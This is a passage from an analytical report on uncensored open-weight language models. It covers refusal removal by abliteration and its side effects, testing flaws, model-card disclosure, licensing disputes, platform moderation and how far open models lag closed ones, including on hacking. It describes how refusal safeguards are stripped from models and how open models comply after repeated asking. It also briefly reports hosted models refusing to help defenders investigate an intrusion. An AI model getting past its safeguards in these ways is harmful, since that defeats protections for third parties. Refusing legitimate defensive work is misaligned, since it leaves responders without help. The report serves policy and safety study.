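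Neither original model ever refused, so the modified models could not answer more questions than the originals. But the modified models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They did so in both rising and falling markets. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models could predict the market, including the more optimistic modified ones.

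Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and the planned test confirmed only the increase in optimism. Another prediction failed, and the third concerned words of doubt. Fafuła settled on the list of those words only after the run, so that result is exploratory. The experiment also used one task, in one language, with models by one maker whose exact method is not fully public.

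It did not compare the results with those of an equally large change to the weights that had nothing to do with refusals, so it is unclear whether removing refusals makes a model optimistic or whether many kinds of edit would. Either way, a person who asked one of these models for advice would get different advice than the original would give, and neither counting refusals nor giving the model an exam would reveal this.

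Ordinary fine-tuning can also have side effects. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave models 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and measured how often the replies were hateful. An uncensored version of a Llama 2 model produced toxic text 10% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the original. A version of a Gemma model without refusals did so only 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original.

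The researchers then fine-tuned an older Gemma model on a general collection of instructions with no intentionally toxic material, and its toxicity rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. This harmless-looking training changed the model far more than refusal removal changed another model, so a model's label is a poor guide to its side effects.

### Faulty files and faulty tests

A modified model may misbehave because of the files that come with it, such as the chat template, which tells the software how to format a conversation for the model. Fafuła compared token counts and found that the modified Gemma came with an outdated template, which wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and symbols. Fafuła then discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original template.

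An earlier pilot study had a different flaw, which was that it compared versions quantized by different programs. The modified model seemed more confident in the pilot, but in the clean comparison, the modified Gemma was slightly less confident than the original.

Such faults are common. Six of the 12 versions in Abliterlitics' first comparison had broken settings files, and seven of the 23 in its second lacked some weights. The tester repaired them all before testing. The maker of two fine-tuned adapters had also published copies with the adapters already merged into the model, but the adapters' changes were so small that rounding to 16 bits erased most of them. People who downloaded the merged copies therefore got models that behaved much more like the original than the versions Abliterlitics tested, which used the separate adapters.

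Most home users run quantized copies, while Abliterlitics tested models at the full 16 bits. For some time the UGI Leaderboard used 4-bit versions because they were closer to what people run. A benchmark result may therefore not hold for the file on a user's computer, even when it is accurate for the maker's weights.

The testers make mistakes too. Abliterlitics reports that one set of its KL figures was wrong by a factor of about 600 because it relied on old data. In another of its runs, 108 of the original model's 400 answers were blank because the requests had failed without an error message. Failed or repeated runs took up 36 of the 77 hours of computing time in the second comparison. Other testers probably make similar errors that they don't notice or don't report.

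Even a correct test contains some noise. Two of the 23 versions had identical weights, but their scores differed by 0.8 points on harmful requests and by 0.5 on GSM8K. Most versions of the smaller Gemma scored slightly above the original on GSM8K, and Abliterlitics suggests that removing refusals can improve mathematics by shortening the model's reasoning. But the version with the highest score wrote longer answers than the original, and the gains were 2 points at most, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

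### Can users' judgement replace benchmarks?

Popularity may be a poor guide to a modified model's quality. In the comparison of 23 versions, the most downloaded had 796,331 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next, but it also had the highest KL divergence. It lost 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 14.4 on IFEval and 20.9 on GSM8K, more than any other version except a few fine-tuned ones. It also complied with fewer harmful requests than most of the other uncensored versions.

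Abliterlitics attributes the model's success to a story that an AI agent had built it unaided, and to promotion by a well-known figure in the community. The project gives no evidence for this explanation, but it is plausible, because people have to download a model before they can discover its faults, and a high download count attracts more people.

For the same reason, the case does not show that users judge models badly after trying them. Some people may have deleted this one within an hour, but the download count would still include their downloads. This is also a single example, and testing whether popularity tracks quality in general would require download figures and benchmark scores for many versions of many models.

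Experienced users have some advantages over benchmarks. They can judge style, and they use the same files as everyone else, including any broken templates. They may therefore be right that a downloaded model is useless even when a benchmark shows that its weights are fine. But users would struggle to notice that a model has lost 5 points on TruthfulQA or become 10 points more optimistic, because no single conversation would reveal it.

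A blind trial would show how much members notice. They could use the original Gemma and several modified versions for a week each, without knowing which was which, and then rank them. If they consistently ranked the damaged versions last, forum opinion would deserve more trust than it does now. Until someone runs such a trial, the most useful forum reports are the ones that describe a specific fault, such as replies that never end, and include the prompt and settings so that others can check.

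## What do makers disclose about modified models?

People usually choose a modified model before anybody has tested it independently, so they depend on its maker's model card. A full card includes the base model's name, the method and data used to change it, the licence, test results, and the model's intended uses and risks. Makers of uncensored models usually name the base model and often give the method, but they seem to disclose risks much less often.

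Hugging Face's model cards have set fields for the base model, datasets and licence, and everything else goes in free text. The site accepts models with these fields empty, so filling them in is largely a matter of custom. The Open LLM Leaderboard required a minimum card length, but only for models entered in its ranking.

### What cards contain, and how often

10a Labs could not trace the base model for 777 (6.3%) of the 12,360 repositories in its survey of uncensored models. Most of these were copies of models repackaged under invented names. Someone who doesn't know the base model can't look up its licence or compare the two versions. Researchers also lose track of models' origins. For some of its analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a modified model's downloads to the original developer by following the parents listed on each model card. If a card lists no parent, the modifier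 keeps the credit, and if it lists several, as a merge's card should, only the first parent gets any.

Makers omit the method more often. Of the original uncensored models, 21% give no sign of which technique was used, and another 17% show signs of abliteration but name no tool. The true gaps are probably larger, because the survey mostly found models whose makers advertised that they had removed refusals.

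Missing details also limit what testers can explain. Hawkins and colleagues tested two popular community versions of each of six models without knowing exactly how the makers had trained them. When one uncensored model was much more toxic than another, the researchers suspected that the makers had used different data, but the documentation didn't include enough detail to confirm this.

Most models on Hugging Face have even less documentation than the uncensored ones. In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) examined about 159,000 models and found that 14% named their training data, 18% mentioned possible bias and 32% stated a licence. The data field may be blank for a good reason, since merging models uses no training data.

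Newer figures cover only popular models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. The figures come from 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which trained annotators labelled. Because the figures are weighted by downloads, the fall could mean that developers became more secretive, that users moved to developers who were already secretive, or both. Hobbyists can't disclose training data that the base model's developer withheld, only the examples they added themselves.

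Makers often publish some test results, partly because software writes them up. In *reaper-abliteration analysis* (2026), DreamFast, the tester behind Abliterlitics, reproduces the part of Heretic that drafts the opening of a model card. The draft links to the base model, credits Heretic, and lists the settings, the KL divergence, and the number of refusals before and after the change. A maker who keeps this text discloses most of the recipe without any effort. But the draft doesn't include results from knowledge or reasoning tests, an intended use, or a warning.

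The automatic text also makes Heretic's models easier to recognise than those made with other tools, so abliterated models with no named tool are less likely to be Heretic's, unless many makers deleted the text. Since May 2026, makers have also had the option to publish a record of the software and hardware they used, according to AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026). Someone else can use this record to regenerate exactly the same model.

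Makers decide what to say about a model's intended use, and some of these statements are advertisements. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored model whose makers described it on its card as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Another maker releases a model's files only to people who accept certain conditions.

| Information | Who expects it | How often makers give it | Source |
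|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Custom and some licences | Traceable for 94% of uncensored repositories | 10a Labs |
| Method | Custom | 62% of original uncensored models show a specific technique | 10a Labs |
| Training data | Left to the maker | 14% of models | Pepe and colleagues |
| Licence | Custom and many base models' licences | 32% of models | Pepe and colleagues |
| Test results | Custom | Ten makers gave a KL divergence in a comparison of 23 versions | Abliterlitics |
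| Intended use | Left to the maker | No reliable figure | |
| Warnings | Left to the maker | 18% of models mention possible bias | Pepe and colleagues |

### Licences that change along the way

Someone who modifies a model cannot grant rights that the base model's developer kept. Suppose someone merges a model under Apache 2.0 with one under Meta's more restrictive terms and labels the result Apache 2.0. A business that relies on the label may break Meta's terms without knowing it.

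*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers 1.86 million models, found that as models are modified, their licences tend to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones, often in breach of the parent model's licence. (A copyleft licence lets people modify a work if they pass on the same freedoms.) Modified models also tend to have shorter model cards than their parents, with more templated and automatically generated text.

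Changing the licence on a modified model doesn't always breach the original licence. Apache 2.0, for example, lets people put their own terms on their modifications as long as they pass on a copy of the licence and keep the original notices. To tell a legitimate change from a mistake, a user has to trace the model's parents back to the first model, which is impossible if one of the model cards doesn't name its parent.

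Some licences make credit compulsory. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the licence, display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" and start the model's name with "Llama 3". Complying with these terms makes the model's origin clear to users and the model easy for Meta to find.

In May 2026 the Heretic project removed all its modified Llama models after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post. *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the exact claims were not fully public and guesses that they concerned the Llama licence. If so, the licence led a well-known project to withdraw its models, although it had mattered little to most individual hobbyists.

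### Why makers share recipes more readily than warnings

Publishing a recipe benefits its maker because other people can check the work, recommend it and build on it, and each new version that names its parent spreads the maker's reputation. Makers disclose less when disclosure puts them at a disadvantage, as some did after Hugging Face began hiding merges on its leaderboard.

Makers get few such rewards for writing warnings. A useful warning takes time, because the maker has to look for faults, and it may put people off the model. Makers of uncensored models announce the most obvious risk in the name because it is also the main attraction. Model cards are more likely to leave out side effects that neither the maker nor the user was looking for, such as a loss of truthfulness.

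Users don't seem to ask for warnings much, either. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models and labelled each thread with the topics it raised. Access and licensing came up 137 times and documentation 72 times, but bias and moderation only four times. Two people labelled most of the threads independently and agreed closely, so the difference is unlikely to reflect one reader's judgement.

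However, nearly all 38 models came from their original developers, and visitors to a modified model's page may have other concerns. Liu and colleagues also left out models whose discussions were mainly political or otherwise non-technical, which probably removed some arguments about censorship. Still, if visitors rarely ask well-funded companies about bias, hobbyists have little reason to expect such questions.

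Being open about a dangerous use may get a maker's model removed. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down an uncensored model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but left up other uncensored models by the same person. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why. If makers conclude that the wording was the problem, they may upload the same kind of model again with different wording.

### A dispute over copied code

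Disputes over credit, by contrast, can prompt a detailed investigation. In April 2026, DreamFast accused a popular maker of uncensored models of secretly copying Heretic. The maker's 22 models together had more than 5 million downloads a month. Since January, users had asked at least five times for methods, benchmarks or proof of the claims on the model cards. The maker told one of them, "Currently it's my own private methods and tools".

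DreamFast recovered six deleted versions of a program called reaper-abliteration and compared the code with Heretic's. The program used all seven of Heretic's file names and 31 of its function names. It also contained 30 of the 32 phrases and word fragments that Heretic searches for to recognise refusals, including fragments cut off at odd points. According to a comment in the code, its author had arranged one list so that it would not "duplicate line-for-line with any fork".

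Weidmann examined the code and called it "an obvious case of outright plagiarism". Heretic's licence, the AGPL, allows copying, but anyone who distributes a modified version must keep the copyright notices, say that they have changed the program, make the source code available and use the same licence. The recovered program had the maker's copyright notice in place of Weidmann's and a different licence, which barred commercial use.

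The maker's side comes from scattered remarks, most of them made before the accusation. The maker said that the tools were custom-made and that different kinds of model needed different approaches. When asked in March about sharing the methods, the maker answered "Not for now" but left open the possibility of sharing them later.

This position has some merit, but the duty to credit Heretic applied because the recovered program had been on PyPI, a public site for Python software, where anyone could download it. The AGPL allows people to modify a program for their own use without publishing anything, and DreamFast accepts that the license covers the program and not the models made with it. The recovered program is also nearly three times as long as Heretic and has eight new modules.

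The evidence of copying is strong, because independent programmers are unlikely to choose so many of the same names and fragments. DreamFast overstates some other points. Its estimate that about 60% of the program is Heretic's core cannot refer to lines of code, since all of Heretic's code is only about a third as long as the program. DreamFast also claims two independent confirmations, but one is from Weidmann, the injured party, and the other is from a tester who measured a model's performance, which doesn't show who wrote the code.

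It is less certain that the maker used this program for the published models. DreamFast assumes so from the name on the code and the release dates. The evidence is better for one of the 22 models, a small one. The changes to its weights matched those in a published Heretic model more closely than fresh runs of Heretic did, which suggests a common origin.

All the recorded requests to the maker were about how the models were made or how well they worked, and none was about misuse. DreamFast chose which requests to list, so they may not be typical. Still, they show that the custom of explaining one's methods has little force, since the models were downloaded millions of times a month while the maker refused to explain. DreamFast also put the recovered versions back online so that readers could check the accusation. This made a program for removing refusals available again after its maker had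 deleted it, but the page presents it only as evidence of copying.

### Could people report problems privately first?

Software security has a long-established way of handling dangerous information. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately and publishes the details once a fix is ready or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. The developer writes the fix, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk.

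This works badly for refusal removal. The developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, and somebody who wants a model without refusals will not install an update that restores them. Users want most software flaws repaired because the flaws put them in danger, whereas an uncensored model mostly endangers people other than its user.

Early warning could still help protect models that have not been released. If researchers told developers about a new method 90 days before publishing it, a developer planning a release in that period could test the model against the method, try to make it more resistant or decide to keep the weights private. Models already released would stay exposed, and people who wanted a vulnerable model could keep using an old one. But hobbyists move to new releases quickly, so more resistant models might make a difference within months.

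A delay also achieves less if someone else is about to make the same discovery, as happened with position interpolation. Warning every developer of open-weight models would mean telling many companies in several countries, and any of them might leak the method. Developers may also have no fix ready when the 90 days end if the method exploits how models represent refusal.

Private reporting suits accidental defects better. If a modified model has missing weights, a broken chat template or a hidden flaw inherited from a parent model, both the maker and the users want it fixed. The maker can upload a corrected version, but this doesn't update redistributors' copies. Someone has to find and notify each redistributor, which is harder when model cards omit the base model. Recording where a model came from may therefore be the most useful form of disclosure for safety.

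Publishing everything needed to regenerate a model exactly helps testers check the maker's claims. But it also means that deleting the weights no longer removes the model, because anyone with the recipe, the base model and suitable hardware can make it again.

When Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusals in 2024, they acknowledged that their method made removing safeguards slightly easier. They argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove the safeguards. They also thought policymakers and researchers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were.

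The first part of that argument looks weaker now that Heretic has automated a method that grew out of their work. But others might soon have found the method, since early research on steering was already public. The argument about fragile safeguards has held up well.

Arditi's remark to Stokel-Walker in November 2026 about feeling "a bit torn" appears in a passage about whether Hugging Face should allow abliterated models, so it does not necessarily express regret about publishing the research. Someone could reasonably defend the paper and still object to hosting the models. The paper also informs developers who want to build stronger safeguards, while a ready-made uncensored model mostly serves people who want them removed.

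## What do the hosting platforms forbid, and what do removals achieve?

A hosting site can stop offering a modified model to new users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts this with closed models, whose developers can see who is using them and can restrict or withdraw them. Once weights are public, hosting sites are the main place where anyone can still limit access.

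### Hugging Face's rules

Everyone who uses Hugging Face accepts its *Terms of Service*, a binding contract that includes its content policy. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the two most relevant bans in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. They cover content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove such content immediately and suspend or close the uploader's account.

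The policy also bans all sexual material involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, before uploading a model, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it could generate such material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas files this clause under a heading about Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere. The clause is stricter than the rules on cyberattacks because it applies to what a model could be used for, regardless of what its maker intended.

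Another clause lets Hugging Face moderate further kinds of content as machine learning changes. ConductAtlas notes that the clause contains no criteria and no commitment to give notice. The company could therefore start removing uncensored models without rewriting its policy.

The rules on attacks don't mention refusals, and the word "designed" leaves it unclear which models they cover. A capable model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but the original may too, with the right jailbreak. Hugging Face would have to remove many ordinary coding models if it judged them by what they can do. Judging them by purpose requires evidence, which is often only the name and the model card. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the company considers a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how it is actually used. Those criteria are little help when a model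 has no stated purpose and runs on private computers.

Hugging Face also has reasons not to treat every uncensored model as a weapon. Schwartz and Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, told NPR that such models can help with security research and with simulating terrorist attacks. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the hosted models it first tried refused to help with the investigation, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

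### GitHub and Civitai

GitHub mostly hosts the programs that modify and run models, and its rules focus more on how people use what it hosts. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* allows "dual-use" security content, which can help both attackers and defenders, and presumes good intentions. It forbids using the site to support ongoing attacks, for example by managing the servers that control infected computers. If people abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict that copy of the project to disrupt an attack. A program like Heretic, which changes a model but doesn't attack anything, does not obviously break this rule.

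A second policy, GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, mentions language models directly. It bars projects that are designed for, or encourage, using them to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, among other things. It usually has more evidence of a project's purpose than Hugging Face does, because an application's code and instructions show much more about what it is for than a file of weights does.

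In May 2025 Civitai, a site mainly for image-generating models, banned all models that depict real people. It was under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Such a ban is easier to apply than a rule based on purpose, because a moderator only has to recognise what the model depicts, but it also removes models that nobody meant to misuse.

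### Gated models

Hugging Face also lets owners gate a model. Visitors can read the model card, but to download the files they must log in, share their username and email address with the owner, and accept the owner's conditions. The owner can approve each request personally or have the site approve all requests automatically.

A gate discourages casual downloads and records who asked for the model. It doesn't control what approved users do next, and any one of them can upload an ungated copy. Meta's application process for the first LLaMA failed in much the same way. When the owner of an uncensored model writes the conditions and approves everyone, the gate may be little more than a disclaimer.

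Hosts can go further by limiting access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR. The report also warns that it can be hard to tell legitimate from malicious uses once weights are public. A host that checked applicants would therefore still have to trust much of what they said.

### How Hugging Face applies its rules

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with Heretic, according to Stokel-Walker. In early October the company removed the model explicitly advertised for cyberattacks but kept the same person's other models, including a gated one made from the same base model.

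If the name broke the rule, that decision fits a policy based on purpose. But in November Stokel-Walker still found several models by other makers that were openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one and not the others. A search for the wording used to market them would easily have found the others, so the company was more likely reacting to a complaint or to publicity about one model.

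The complaints process may discourage reports. Anyone can report a repository for ethical or legal reasons, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so the maker and the maker's followers can see the complaint and who made it. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

Enforcement is also uneven where the rules are clearer, so vague wording can't be the only cause. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy*, published in June 2023, made consent a central principle, including consent to how people's identities are represented. Two years later, journalists found hundreds of tools on the site for making pornographic deepfakes of female celebrities. The company removed some, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many others were still there in June 2026, and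 that most of the uploaders identified earlier appeared to have kept their accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

### When a large redistributor disappeared

The removal of one model is weak evidence of what a larger campaign would achieve. A better case is the second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs survey, an account that had published 936 repackaged uncensored models. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after the researchers collected their data.

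10a Labs argues that removing a producer's repository hardly reduces a model's availability, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and in other registries such as Ollama's. It also calls redistribution the bottleneck, because a few accounts make most of the copies. In its view, developers build on models already in a convenient format, so losing a large redistributor would affect users more than losing a typical producer.

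The missing account is weak evidence for the first claim, although 10a Labs uses it that way. The account redistributed models rather than producing them, and its 936 repositories were themselves the copies that are supposed to survive. 10a Labs writes that these copies persist elsewhere but reports no new count. It also doesn't say who removed the account, which matters because an owner banned by Hugging Face might return under another name, while one who lost interest is unlikely to come back.

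Going by the survey's totals, the loss removed about 11% of all copies and lowered the average from 2.4 per original to 2.1. The largest account's share of the remaining copies would have risen from 36% to 40%. But users want particular models, so the effect on them depended on which versions remained. If another account had converted the same model, they lost almost nothing. If only the full-size original remained, they had to convert it or ask someone else to. If the original was also gone, they needed a copy from somebody's private disk.

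The first of these outcomes may have been the most common. The missing account chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring, and the largest account converts many such models. Without a list that matches the two accounts' copies model by model, the overlap is a guess.

### Would others take over?

10a Labs' second claim depends on large redistributors being hard to replace. Models are easy to convert, and others filled TheBloke's place, which suggests that large redistributors are not hard to replace. But a newcomer would need time to match the largest account's software and request page, and even a short interruption could mean that fewer people try a new model.

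It also matters whether a site removes one account or bans a type of model. If it removes an account, a new user can upload the same files there again, but a ban forces people to find another host. Civitai's users began organising an archive on Discord when the site hinted at a change, and worked faster once it announced the ban and gave uploaders a short time before removal. They then re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face. Advance notice and a more permissive host made this easy. If Hugging Face banned uncensored models, no Western site of similar size would be an obvious replacement, though Chinese hosts already carry many of them.

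Some people are preparing for that possibility. A post on the PyTorch Korea forum describes a members-only archive that shares models by BitTorrent and rewards members for keeping rare ones available. On 30 November 2026 the archive listed only 33 items, 23 of them uncensored. All 30 Hugging Face repositories they came from were still online and ungated the next day, so the archive was only a precaution so far.

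The post is also relevant to members' fear that removals would drive people to less trustworthy channels. The archived files matched the originals exactly, so a torrent is not necessarily unsafe. But the check compared them with the versions on Hugging Face, and after a ban new users would have to rely on checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) that somebody had saved beforehand.

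Files on established sites can be dangerous as well. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face in late November. It found five malicious GGUF repositories. Two were presented as uncensored models and had a program for controlling the victim's computer hidden in the file. People had downloaded the repositories 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. One copy was still available through Ollama, even though few people would defend keeping such files online.

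### What would settle the question

10a Labs recorded the missing account's repositories before they disappeared, so researchers could use that list for a follow-up study. They could check, for each of the 936 copies, whether the original was still online, whether another quantized copy existed on the day of the removal, and how soon a new one appeared. They could also check whether GitHub applications that pointed to the account broke or switched to another source.

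The study would need a comparison group, because popular models gain new copies anyway. Suppose 60% of the affected models gained a new copy within six weeks, compared with 10% of similar models that had no copies removed. About 50 percentage points would then be due to people replacing what was removed. If both groups gained copies at the same rate, and few affected models had another copy to begin with, the removals would have had a real effect. Downloads of the surviving copies would help show whether users moved to them or gave up.

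One case would not be enough, since a redistributor with a different role might be harder to replace. Hugging Face's public archive of the takedown notices it receives could supply more cases with known dates. But the notices are complaints from outsiders, so the archive may leave out removals that the company decided on itself.

### Nvidia's purchase

Hugging Face, which sets these rules, could soon have a new owner. On 2 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion in shares to keep its staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*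 that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

There is no sign that the agreement has changed the content policy. The archived text is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by 21 October 2026. Stokel-Walker's November description of the rules on cyberattacks matches that text.

Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to the community and compatible with competitors' chips. It has also warned that government limits on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin are a risk to the business. Such limits could affect hobbyists more than any change in moderation, because so many modified models are built on Chinese ones.

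### What the law asks of modifiers

Few legal duties apply specifically to a hobbyist who modifies a model and publishes the result. The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing such duties. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with exemptions for some open releases. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider, but their duties then cover only the modification.

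Under a rough threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean training it on about 5 trillion more. A hobbyist who fine-tunes all its weights on 100 million tokens uses 1/50,000 of that. Merging and abliteration involve no further training in the usual sense, so they also fall far below the threshold.

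The threshold saves hobbyists a lot of paperwork when they change a model's style or format. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's safety behaviour has changed, since removing its refusals can take only minutes on suitable hardware. Someone who did this would not become a provider, and neither would someone who used a thousand times as much computing power to teach a model to write better poetry.

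Hosting sites have clearer duties. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must let people report illegal content and must normally tell uploaders why it removed something. It does not have to explain removals to journalists. Brandstätter (2026) reported in July that the European Commission was examining claims that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults. The Commission cited both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Such pressure could indirectly affect people who modify models by making the site stricter.

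OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that China's main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Under those rules, running a public chatbot on a modified model creates obligations that using the model privately does not.

Copyright and licence terms affect individual hobbyists more directly, as Meta's notice to the Heretic project showed. A rights holder can ask Hugging Face to take down a model. According to ConductAtlas, if the uploader sends a valid objection, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, but few hobbyists could afford to test the question in court. A developer that wanted modified versions of its model removed might therefore have more success complaining that a licence notice is missing than that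 the model no longer refuses harmful requests.

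## Can community activity be used to forecast when a capability will spread?

Community activity is a poor guide to when a capability will spread. When a capable model becomes available without refusals depends mainly on when its developer publishes the weights, because hobbyists usually remove the refusals within days or weeks. Their activity is a better guide to how many modified versions will circulate, although a forecast based on a simple trend would have been badly wrong in late 2025.

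### Three different dates

A forecast that a capability "will spread" could mean any of these:

- Somebody has published a downloadable model that has the capability.
- A downloadable model has the capability and will use it on request, even for purposes its developer trained it to refuse.
- Many people can run such a model, at home or on rented computers.

The dates can be months apart. An uncensored version of a trillion-weight model might appear within a week of the original's release and still be useless to almost everyone who downloads models for a home computer. A forecast of the third date also has to specify how many people and what kind of hardware they use, or nobody can check it afterwards.

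### A sum of delays

If the clock starts when a closed model first shows a capability, the wait until many people can run a willing model is roughly a sum of four delays:

total delay = open lag + modification + repackaging + adoption

The open lag lasts until somebody publishes weights with the same capability. Modification then lasts until a version without refusals appears, repackaging until somebody converts that version for ordinary hardware, and adoption until enough people can run it.

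The delays can overlap, since some people convert the original model while others are still removing its refusals. Modification adds no delay if the model never refused or if a simple prompt gets past its refusals. Only the open lag has been measured often enough for a forecaster to rely on the figures, and those vary considerably.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of each major open model's weights and the first day a public closed model had scored at least as well on a general index. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which was released on 1 December 2026. The shortest lag he gives is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November.

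The gap grows by one day each day until the next open release. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models, but its gap had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed. The gap at release is the better figure for a forecast. The method also leaves out closed scores that no open model has reached yet, such as Claude Fable 5.2's, so if open developers were falling behind, the published lags would be slow to show it.

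The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months, from October 2025. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. The scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, both fall within that range. The estimated lag of a single model could therefore be wrong by months, though an average over many models is more reliable.

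Mozilla measured the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and that length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models lag by about 4.4 months (log₂(1.74) × 5.5). By the same estimate, open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but small errors in either rate would change that date a lot.

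The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers may aim for good scores on well-known tests, so the shorter lags may understate the real gap.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking skills of two open models from 2026 with those of closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six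 to ten months behind closed models.

| What the test measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, at release | 64 to 175 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
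| Hacking, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

It is unclear whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the model about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. Epoch AI's figures show the reverse. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, compared with Epoch AI's average of four months for general ability. A forecaster estimating when a particular skill will arrive should use the lag for that skill, with a margin of several months.

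### From release to a willing version

There is much less evidence about the next two delays. 10a Labs recorded when each uncensored model appeared, but did not report how long after its base model's release. The operators of the large online catalogue of uncensored models say they track this delay, so it can be measured.

Indirect evidence suggests that the usual wait for an uncensored version is short. One account removed the refusals from models in 72 families in 79 days, so the work on each model can't have taken long. Makers also have a reason to hurry, because interest in a new model fades within weeks. In the 2023 context-length case, a redistributor converted 13 families of models within days. These examples involve popular models or very active people, and an uncensored version of an obscure model might take much longer to appear or never appear.

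A user may not need a modified version. The open models' safeguards did little to obstruct AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. For models like these, the first two dates in the list above are practically the same.

### GLM-5.3, counted in days

GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai, is a good worked example because several of its dates are public. The capability here is building a complete, working cyberattack without human help.

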